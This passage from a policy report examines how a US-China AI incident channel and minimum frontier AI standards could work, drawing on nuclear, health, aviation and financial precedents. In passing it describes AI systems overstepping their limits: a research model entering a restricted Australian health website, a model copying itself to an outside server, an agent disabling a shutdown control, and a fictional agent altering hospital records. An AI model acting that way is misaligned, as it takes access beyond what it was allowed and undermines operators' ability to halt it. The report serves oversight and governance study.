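| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Main exceptions | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons accidents (1971) | An incident or alarm that could risk nuclear war; a launch towards the other country | Immediately; launches "in advance" | Not specified | Accidents with no risk of war | Mostly secret |
| Incidents at sea (1972) | A planned action that endangers ships or aircraft | Usually 3–5 days ahead | A warning to avoid the area | Submerged submarines; territorial waters | Repeated violations, which the navies discuss |
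| Nuclear accidents (1986) | A release that could matter for safety in another state | "Forthwith" | Nature, time and place, followed by details | Nuclear weapons | No state reported the 2017 ruthenium release |
| Missile launches (1988) | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | Date, launch area and impact area | Cruise missiles; shorter-range missiles launched from land | No reported disruption |
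| Health Regulations (2005) | Two yes answers out of four, or one case of a listed disease | 24 hours after assessment | Cases, laboratory results, spread and response | None for diseases, but slow assessment delays the deadline | China slow in 2020; South Africa prompt in 2021 |

The missile launch agreement has the clearest trigger and probably the best record. It has succeeded partly because a planned test is easier to announce than an accident, and partly because under its wording officials only have to decide whether a launch is of a listed missile, not whether it is dangerous. Negotiators can do the same for accidents by listing some events that always require a report, as the Health Regulations do for smallpox. They would still need a broader test for unforeseen events, as any AI agreement would.

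A notification deadline should run from an event that others can check, such as the first report to a national authority. If it runs from the end of an assessment, a government can postpone it by prolonging the assessment. An early deadline is realistic only if governments can send a short, uncertain first message and add details later, as the 1986 convention allows.

Other parties also need the right to ask questions and get answers by a deadline, even if the first state has reported nothing. This is probably the best remedy when a state judges its own case too leniently. It works only if someone outside the country notices something, as WHO did with the outbreak in Wuhan and the Swedish plant workers did after Chernobyl, so it doesn't help when an accident leaves no trace abroad.

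Whether a government reports an accident it could hide depends largely on what it expects to happen afterward. The 1972 agreement helps because naval officers can discuss a mistake without turning it into a diplomatic protest. For larger accidents, a written promise not to punish prompt reports could help, although the response to Omicron suggests that frightened governments may break it. Practical help, such as money or technical support, might persuade a government to report more than the promise would.

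## How would an AI incident channel work?

An AI incident channel would connect two governments, but most warnings would start with a company noticing a problem and telling its own government. Officials there would assess the report and, if the event met the notification threshold, notify the other government. The two governments would then exchange questions and answers, arrange technical help if either wanted it, and agree when to close the case.

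A warning stops if anyone along the way lacks the information or a reason to pass it on. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the planned US-China channel has no means of enforcement or verification. The most detailed design comes from Elmgren and Koh, two researchers at the think tank IAPS. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, they recommend a voluntary link between civilian agencies for sharing technical facts, with accusations left to other forums. They wrote after the Beijing summit of May 2026 and called their advice provisional.

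### Detection by a company

A developer can see that a user is asking its model for help with a weapon, or that a system under test has reached computers it shouldn't. Police and hospitals see only the harm that follows, if any does. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry", and add that developers have the least incentive to report what they see. But a developer that discovers a theft of its model weights usually cannot see what the thief does with them.

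Governments have to decide how thoroughly companies must look for incidents. A company that never checks how people use its models will have little to report, even under a strict reporting law. But checking all use would be expensive and would intrude on users' privacy.

Open models are even harder to monitor, because their developers cannot watch the copies that other people run. Most Chinese models are open, while the leading American companies mostly run their models on computers they control. The United States might therefore have more incidents to report than China, even if both governments were equally honest. Officials who judged the channel by the number of notices could wrongly conclude that American companies were careless or that China was hiding something.

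### The report to government

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The first report would briefly describe what led to the incident, its effects and how the developer had responded. Agency staff would monitor the reporting phone line or mailbox around the clock.

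Existing rules mostly allow more time. The table gives the deadlines as adopted in 2025, before any later amendments.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
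| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state government | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

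A government can pass on only what it knows, and these rules could leave Washington uninformed for days. Suppose a Californian developer learns that its model has broken into computers in China without endangering anyone. If this counts as an incident under SB 53 at all, the developer has 15 days to report it to a state emergency office, which would then have to alert the federal government. Until that happened, American officials could honestly tell China that they knew of no incident.

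The three sets of rules also apply mainly to companies that develop large models. A business that builds an AI agent on someone else's model may have no duty to report under any of them, although it may be the first to notice that the agent has gone wrong.

A warning about an AI incident can take months to reach a government. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of an Australian government website for health statistics on 18 June 2026. The company notified the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported that the warning went to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese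 complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). There were also delays inside the Australian government, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A named contact on each side would have solved the problem of the public inbox, but it would not have made OpenAI send the message earlier. To get earlier reports, governments need short deadlines that vary with the event. Ortega notes that American nuclear plants must report within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. A similar scale for AI could require a telephone call within an hour while harm is continuing, and a written report the next day.

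### Assessment

The agency that receives the report must judge whether an AI system caused the event, whether the danger is continuing and whether the other government needs to know. Ortega would have developers do some of this work before releasing a model, by writing a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack an electricity network, and a user then got such help, the developer would have to report it without first estimating the damage.

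Developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency could review the arguments before release. But the proposal covers only models that are already public, so it would not have applied to the research model that entered the Australian website.

Assessment also requires an office with the right staff. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the US State Department, which already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, could lead with technical support from CAISI. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead. Diplomats could word the notices and engineers could interpret them. But each extra office adds delay, and a security agency might want to keep the details secret.

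As of late September 2026, the arrangement was much simpler. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes it as an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. Both are senior politicians who can reach their presidents quickly but cannot examine a faulty model. Asia Society warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

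### The notification threshold

A harm-based threshold counts deaths, injuries or damage. SB 53 sets one at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Outsiders can check such figures, but often too late for them to serve as a warning. Gomez and colleagues found that, in most cases, both SB 53 and the EU AI Act require a company to report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to harm such as a death or injury.

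A threshold based on capability depends on what the AI system can do. For example, governments might have to report any theft or loss of control of a model that can break into well-defended networks. This gives earlier warning, but the two sides would need to agree on how to test models, and each notice would reveal something about how capable a secret model was. The threshold also leaves out weaker models, which can do serious damage if someone connects them to important equipment.

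A threshold based on cross-border reach covers only events that have affected another country. These are the events a foreign government most needs to understand, but the threshold misses early signs of trouble within a single country. It can also include too many events, because people in many countries use the same chatbots and almost any fault in a popular one crosses a border.

The table applies the three thresholds to five events. The harm column uses the Californian figures, and the last column counts only effects that have already reached another country.

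| Event | Harm | Capability | Cross-border reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent built on an ordinary model disrupts foreign hospitals for a day, but nobody dies | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Local thieves copy a frontier model's weights but have not used them | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| A frontier model copies itself to an outside server in the same country, and its developer deletes the copy after an hour | Missed | Caught | Missed |
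| A fault in an ordinary model kills 60 factory workers, and foreign factories use the same model | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| People use an image generator to make thousands of sexual fakes an hour, with victims in many countries | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Negotiators could combine the thresholds by adapting the four-question test in the International Health Regulations:

1. Has the event seriously harmed people or essential services, or could it soon do so?
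2. Did the AI system do something that its operator did not intend?
3. Has the event affected another country, or could it?
4. Could another government mistake the event for a deliberate attack?

A government would send a notice if it answered yes to at least two of the questions, including the first or the fourth. If any two were enough, a chatbot that unexpectedly insulted foreign users would qualify on the second and third. The fourth question replaces the one about travel and trade restrictions, and similarly makes the danger of an overreaction a reason to report.

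The test clearly covers the hospitals and the factory. Its application to the stolen weights and the copied model is less clear, because officials could disagree about whether serious harm was likely. Governments could solve this by listing some events that always require a notice. Gomez and colleagues propose three: AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model.

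A single fake image would rarely concern another government, but Gomez and colleagues would assess incidents with a shared cause together, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures. One of their real examples peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. A problem like this is serious but continues for weeks, so regulators could discuss it at ordinary meetings. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to sudden events that need an urgent, large-scale response.

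Gomez and colleagues tried their own, longer test of eight criteria on ten incidents. Under the test, five incidents warranted international coordination, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response. The test worked best on sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear. It excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed AI was involved. Ten cases are too few to show how often the test would fail, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

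Some disagreements are about what the channel is for. One of the ten incidents was a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude against organisations in several countries. Under Gomez and colleagues' test, it would go to the highest level. Elmgren and Koh would keep it off the channel, because they exclude hostile acts that investigators have clearly attributed to a state. Their rule is more practical for a channel between rivals, since a government will not report its own spying, but it can apply only after investigators know who was responsible.

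The governments may also disagree about what counts as serious. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might want to be notified when a foreign model spreads forbidden political material that American officials would regard as free speech. A short list of agreed events would avoid some of these arguments.

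Honest officials could disagree about whether OpenAI's pause in September 2026 called for a notice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause began on the day Bessent proposed the alert system to the Chinese delegation in Manhattan. A capability threshold would probably require a notice, because the company considered the event serious enough to halt its most important work, but a harm threshold would require one only if the model had hurt someone.

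The answer to the second of the four questions is yes, the answer to the third is arguable, and a yes to the first or fourth is doubtful. Whether a notice was required would then depend on whether limited internet access counts as a loss of control, which would always require one. American officials could say that the company had contained the problem, and Chinese officials could reply that other developers needed to know how it happened. An optional, less urgent notice would suit such a case better than an alarm.

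### Notice to the other government

Elmgren and Koh would let each government decide whether to send a notice, because joining a voluntary channel requires little of it. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed an agreement modelled on the 1971 US-Soviet accord. The proposed agreement could also cover advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. A duty to notify would give officials a reason to report an incident when staying silent was more convenient, but China and the United States would be slower to accept it.

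Ruhl would allow the two countries to use existing lines instead of building a new one. The military line seems too slow. According to Elmgren and Koh, a call requires 48 hours' notice, while Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, says that each side has 48 hours to respond. An AI accident could be over by then. Officials on the line may also lack the expertise to explain a technical fault.

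A notice could also concern an AI system from outside the sender's country. Ruhl imagined China learning that a system built in a third country was acquiring resources on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China and the United States might then have only minutes to work together. The channel Bessent described, in which each side reports on its own models, would not cover this case.

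### Questions, technical help and closure

The receiving government should confirm within minutes that it has received the notice, even if it has nothing else to say yet. It will probably first ask whether the AI system is still running, who controls it and what else it might affect. The sender has to be able to reply "we do not know", because if its officials guess wrong, the receiving government may doubt the rest of their account.

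Either government could then ask for technical help. The company might list what its system changed, or its engineers might speak directly to the people repairing the damage. Such help could expose secrets. Jeffrey Ding, whose work on nuclear safety cooperation Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that sharing more complex safety technology takes closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. Help with AI incidents will therefore be easier if the injured side needs to know only what a system did, not how the company built it.

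To close a case, both governments should agree that the danger has passed and record what remains unknown. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding a joint consultation and review after each incident. Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, and a similar rule would make companies and governments more willing to explain their mistakes. The rule would be hard to keep if people had died and their families wanted compensation. The two governments could leave claims to the courts and limit their review to preventing a repeat.

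### An invented case: the hospital computers

A small company in Country A runs an AI agent that orders medical supplies. It built the agent on another developer's model. One night the agent enters the computers of six hospitals in Country B and starts changing patient records. Nobody at the company has noticed, and neither government knows whether this is an accident, a crime or an attack.

| Hour | With a working channel | Without a channel |
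|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospital staff lose access to records. They switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere. | The same |
| 1 | Country B's cyber agency traces the activity to computers in Country A but cannot tell who controls them. | The same |
| 2 | Country B's duty officer asks Country A what it knows. Country A confirms receipt and starts looking. | Country B calls Country A's embassy, where the night staff do not understand the problem. |
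| 3 | Officials in Country A find the company through the data centre that rents it computers. | Ministers in Country B discuss a possible attack. |
| 4 | The company shuts the agent down. Country A sends its first full message. | The agent is still running. |
| 5 | Country B sees that the activity has stopped and asks whether other hospitals are at risk. | News sites report a foreign cyberattack. |
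| 8 | The company supplies a list of changes, and the hospitals begin restoring their records. | An engineer notices the fault and shuts the agent down. The company calls its lawyers but not its government. |
| 12 | The hospitals accept ambulances again. | Country B prepares to retaliate against computers in Country A. |
| 24 | Country B announces that the event was probably an accident. | Country A says it was not involved. Country B does not believe it. |

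At hour 2, Country A's officials know only what Country B has told them. They can already answer yes to three of the four questions: hospitals cannot treat patients normally, the event has crossed a border, and it looks like an attack. They do not yet know whether an AI system is responsible. A reasonable suspicion that one is should be enough, because if the rules required proof, Country A could refuse to use the channel in the hours when it mattered most.

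The first full message must be short, so that translators can finish it in minutes. If the disruption began at 01:00 Coordinated Universal Time, the message sent at 05:00 could read:

> This is an urgent notice about an AI incident. At about 01:00 today, an AI agent run by a private company in our country began changing records in hospitals in yours. We know of six hospitals, and there may be others. The company says it shut the agent down at 04:50, but we have not yet confirmed this. We have no evidence that any government directed the activity, and we are still checking. We do not know why the agent did this or whether it copied patient data. We have told the company to keep its records and list every change the agent made. Please keep your records too. Our engineers are ready to speak to yours. We will write again by 06:00, even if we have learned nothing new.

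With the channel, the agent runs for four hours instead of eight, and Country B has an explanation before its ministers decide how to respond. The channel does not help patients in the first hours. Much of the benefit also depends on Country A being able to find the company quickly, which it would need to arrange separately.

Country B should verify the message. The activity stopped when Country A said it did, but an attacker could also stop on purpose. The list of changes is better evidence because hospital staff can compare it with their own records. Investigators could later examine the company's instructions to the agent.

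The result would be worse if the company had discovered the fault at hour 1 and kept quiet. Country A might then use the channel to say, honestly, that it knew of no AI incident. When Country B traced the agent to the company, that statement would look like a lie. A channel could therefore increase suspicion if companies had no domestic duty to report incidents. Even without a channel, Country B might not retaliate, because its investigators might identify the company on their own or its leaders might wait for better evidence.

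### How AI differs from nuclear weapons, and resembles disease

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that private companies do much of the work on AI, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that it develops quickly and unpredictably. Each of these differences affects an incident channel. Armed forces control nuclear missiles, so a president can ask a general what happened, but in the hospital case officials first have to find a small company that may not know what its agent is doing.

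AI incidents are as hard to attribute as other cyber incidents, and the owner of the computers involved may not know that an AI system is using them. States can give a day's notice of a planned missile test, but an AI agent can act in many places within minutes. Unlike the Chernobyl accident, which spread fallout abroad, the theft of a model may leave no sign in other countries.

Nuclear history is still useful despite these differences. Hatz argues that people can learn even from nuclear policies that would fail for AI, and that the comparison helps them describe how rivals behave. The Cold War record remains a good guide to whether leaders will answer a message, though not to where the message will come from.

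Yang thinks disease is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for most AI risk. A few states keep nuclear weapons in known places under a chain of command, whereas AI models spread to many users. Yang cites OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. Chinese models grew from a small share of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, and American companies are among the users. A dangerous fault in a popular model could therefore appear in many countries at once, much as an outbreak does, and the first people to notice might be customers with no link to either government.

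The comparison with public health supports a wider network than a direct line between two governments. Health officials collect reports from doctors and laboratories and look for patterns. An AI office could do the same with reports from developers, customers and security researchers. It could also ask the other government about a report that came from another source, as WHO can.

Disease reporting is an imperfect model too. Companies own AI systems and can lose money when someone reports a problem with one, which isn't true of viruses. Publishing a virus's genetic sequence helps laboratories make tests, but publishing the details of a flaw in an AI system may help attackers exploit the flaw before anyone can fix it. Companies can also switch off a model that runs on their own computers, which nobody can do to a virus. And an AI incident may lead a government to suspect a deliberate attack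 by a rival, which outbreaks rarely do, so governments still need something like a hotline for cases such as the hospitals.

### Regular contact before a crisis

Under several proposals, officials would use the channel routinely. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep it in working order. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue based on the US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. The dialogue would develop shared definitions and include technical officials and companies. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also say that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

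Agreeing on shared definitions takes time, which is one reason to start early. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no common criteria for when an incident deserves a notice or how to respond to one. Officials who first discuss these questions during an emergency could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

Experience with China gives some support for establishing contact before a crisis. In 2020, US officials learned that the Chinese military feared an American attack. According to Ruhl, General Mark Milley reportedly used the military line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. But regular meetings do not guarantee that the other side will answer. In 2022, China suspended talks with the US because of a dispute over Taiwan, including those under the maritime agreement. Elmgren and Koh would use civilian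 agencies partly because military contacts are more likely to be disrupted by such disputes.

The two offices could begin with a daily test message and a few exercises a year. An exercise based on the hospital case would show whether the night staff could translate a notice, find an engineer and reply within the hour. Neither government would have to reveal anything about a real model to take part.

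## What would minimum AI standards contain, and who would enforce them?

Minimum standards for frontier AI would probably require a published safety plan, tests for dangerous capabilities before release, protection of model weights and the ability to halt a running system. European and American rules already address plans, tests and, less firmly, weights, but none requires a company to show that it can halt a system. Each government would enforce the standards on its own companies. Other governments could pressure a lax government through peer review, audits, public lists or trade restrictions, all of which states have tried in other fields.

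### A published safety plan

A safety plan explains which dangers a company looks for in its models, which test results would lead it to consider a model too dangerous, and what it would then do. A useful plan is specific enough for outsiders to later compare the company's conduct with its promises. For example, the company might promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen until experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The plan would also name the person who decides whether to release the model.

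California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects and to comply with it. Developers must describe how they identify dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't define how much risk is too much, so a company can meet the requirement while promising very little. It can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Since a company can face a penalty for breaking its own promises, its lawyers may advise it to make fewer.

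The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers have already backslid on safety commitments. New York's existing law, like California's, leaves the quality of developers' safety frameworks largely to the companies. A New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have regulators set minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028.

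### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Before release, testers would try to make the model do dangerous work, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a copy of a company's network. They should also test it without its safeguards, because a thief or a skilled user may remove them. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, signed voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

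A standard that merely requires "testing" would let a company comply by running too few tests to be informative. If testers try 300 times to get past a model's safeguards and always fail, they can be fairly confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent, provided their attempts resemble those of real attackers. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After only ten failures, by the same reasoning, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

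Tests also matter little if a bad result has no consequences. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred companies from releasing high-risk models, but legislators removed this rule, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Companies that sign the EU code must use criteria for acceptable risk to decide whether to proceed, but they write the criteria themselves.

Testing a model at release is too late if it causes trouble while still in internal use, as the OpenAI research model did when it entered the Australian health website. California and New York partly address this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use.

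### Protection of model weights

To protect model weights, a company would restrict who can access them, monitor that access and hire outside experts to attempt a theft. It could also limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If the only outgoing connection carries 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy the model, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits.

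A standard would have to specify which attackers the company must be able to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels, from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the most capable governments. The EU code similarly requires companies to set a security goal, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. California and New York require a company to describe how it secures its unreleased weights, but they don't require any particular level of protection. A company could therefore comply with either state's law by producing an impressive list of policies, even if dozens of contractors still had passwords they no longer needed.

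Securing model weights may be the easiest standard for rival governments to keep, because it protects a company's own business whatever its competitors do. It is less clear how much governments would help. American and Chinese spies may want to steal the other country's models, so neither government is likely to reveal which weaknesses it knows about.

### The ability to halt a system

To halt a model reliably, a company needs a current list of everywhere the model runs, including rented data centres and internal research projects. It also needs a way to cut off those computers that works from outside them, because an AI agent might disable a control it can reach. Duty staff must be able to act without waiting for an executive. Regular drills would show how long a halt takes and whether any copies keep running.

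A company could technically comply with a shutdown requirement by installing a button that turns off its public chatbot but leaves its internal agents running. It might also be afraid to use a working switch because hospitals depend on the model, so a serious standard would require backup arrangements for essential customers.

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. Critics had objected to the shutdown provision, among others (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The later bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York did not include a shutdown requirement. Such a rule might attract less opposition if it covered only copies of a model running on computers that the developer owns or rents, and not modified copies that other people run.

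### What existing rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with binding duties under the AI Act. The Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

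California and New York require identical safety frameworks and release reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. The EU normally starts applying its strictest rules at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of that threshold.

China's main binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of them. These thresholds are more measurable than anything in California's law. Most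 of the 31 risks listed in the standard concern content, such as material that threatens the state or discriminates against a group, but China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which the government updated in September 2025, also covers weapons and loss of control.

| Requirement | EU code | California and New York | China's binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Goes to the regulator; the company publishes a summary where needed | The company publishes it, with redactions | Safety measures go to the regulator; no published plan for catastrophic risks |
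| Tests before release | Required, usually with outside evaluators | The company summarises its own assessments; outside testing is optional | Required for many public services, but mostly about content |
| Protection of weights | Required, against attackers the company names | The company describes its practices | General cybersecurity duties |
| Ability to halt | No proof required, but the regulator can order a recall under the AI Act | No proof required | Providers must stop illegal output, but need not prove they can halt every copy |

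CSIS compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks and found that all of them included a published safety plan, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. They overlap enough that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could draft a template framework that draws on both the EU code and SB 53. Chinese rules also include an assessment before release, but not publication of a safety plan.

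The most likely common minimum is therefore a written safety plan and testing before public release, with the company's own government able to inspect both. The tests would check whether a model can help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks. Each government could decide how much to publish. China would need to add these subjects to its existing approval process, while the United States would need a federal law or a much wider set of voluntary agreements.

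At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies including China's Zhipu AI agreed to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* urges Congress to build on the state laws, and Anthropic (2026) wants developers to test for four listed risks and publish the results. This support makes minimum standards easier to adopt, but it may also mean that the leading companies expect little burden from them.

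The largest gap is in the ability to halt a system. A regulator in Brussels or Beijing can order a company to withdraw a service, but the order has little effect if the company cannot find every running copy.

### Senator Cantwell's proposal for measurable standards

On 7 October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, proposed that federal experts write the requirements that state laws leave to companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop measurable standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a company could not release such a model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. The standards would also cover loss of human control and agents that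 escape from test environments.

NIST would have to turn these subjects into measurable requirements. For the safeguard test above, it would have to decide how many attempts are enough, how skilled the attackers must be and what success rate is acceptable. These requirements would give American negotiators a concrete text to offer other countries. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that Cantwell also wants common standards with allies and a secure emergency line to China. In September she and 16 colleagues had asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on standards for developing and testing frontier models.

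The framework is only a proposal, and it comes amid a dispute about state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law should replace the states' separate rules, which are costly and confusing for companies. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to let states set stricter rules than Congress does, and to have the government set binding standards instead of trusting companies to write their own.

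China would not accept rules that NIST wrote alone. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, suggest using a committee in which engineers already write AI standards for two international bodies, ISO and IEC. They argue that rivals can share a testing method without revealing how to build the system it tests. ISO standards are voluntary, but they could quickly gain some legal force because California and New York already require companies to explain how they incorporate international standards.

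### National enforcement

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the main duties cover. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

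Regulators also need to know whether a company is telling the truth. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their safeguards and the government checks their claims. It concludes that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. An international minimum would have the same weakness in every country whose regulator lacked technical staff, and other governments would want a way to find out which countries those were.

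### Peer review of nuclear safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, sets general duties for countries with civilian nuclear power plants. Each must assess the safety of its plants and keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Every three years, each government reports on how it meets these duties. Other governments send written questions, and experts discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna, but the convention provides no penalties.

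Most countries with nuclear power plants take part, and the questions force officials to explain their weak points to people who understand them. But Japan went through these reviews for more than a decade while its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan created an independent regulator in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required new reactors to be safer and older ones to be upgraded. The United States and other countries opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a nonbinding declaration.

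Governments could start a similar review for AI quickly, because no one would have to open a data centre to foreign inspectors. The United States might have to explain why no federal law requires developers to test their models, and China why its approval process concentrates on content. But reviewers would know only what each government told them, so they could spot a missing law more easily than they could catch a company secretly ignoring one.

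### Aviation audits

Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) may depart from its standards if they declare the differences, but they have a commercial reason to meet them. A country only has to recognise another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if the rules behind them are at least as strict as the ICAO minimum, so airlines from a country that falls short may be unable to fly abroad.

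The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made regular safety audits mandatory in 1999. Its auditors examine each country's aviation regulator, including its laws, inspectors and licensing, rather than every airline. In recent years, countries have on average put in place a little over two-thirds of what the auditors check.

Thailand shows how an audit can lead to change. ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses there in 2015, and ICAO published a formal safety concern. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the US aviation regulator lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reorganised its regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft, so the pressure came from countries that Thai airlines wanted to fly to.

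An AI version could offer companies a similar reward. If the EU and the United States trusted each other's regulators, a developer could test a model once and sell it in both markets. Auditors would examine the regulators, not the models, which would protect secrets. Declaring differences from the standards would also be useful, since other countries would know, for example, that California does not require outside testing. However, users in Tokyo can download a foreign model without permission, whereas an airline needs permission to land there.

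### Financial evaluations and public lists

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Assessors from other countries judge a country's laws and whether those laws work. FATF places countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan to fix them. It calls on other countries to take protective measures against the few on its blacklist.

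Banks do much of the enforcement, because they check transactions with listed countries more closely. An IMF paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a grey listing. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime.

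FATF has been better at getting governments to comply on paper than at making their laws effective. It reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to enforce them.

Powerful countries are harder to pressure. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but in 2023 and 2024 its members did not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

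For AI, cloud companies, insurers and large customers could take the place of the banks by avoiding models from a listed country. That might work well against a small country that attracted developers with weak rules. It would be much harder to apply to the United States or China, which have most of the frontier developers and enough influence to keep themselves off a list.

### Common export rules for nuclear suppliers

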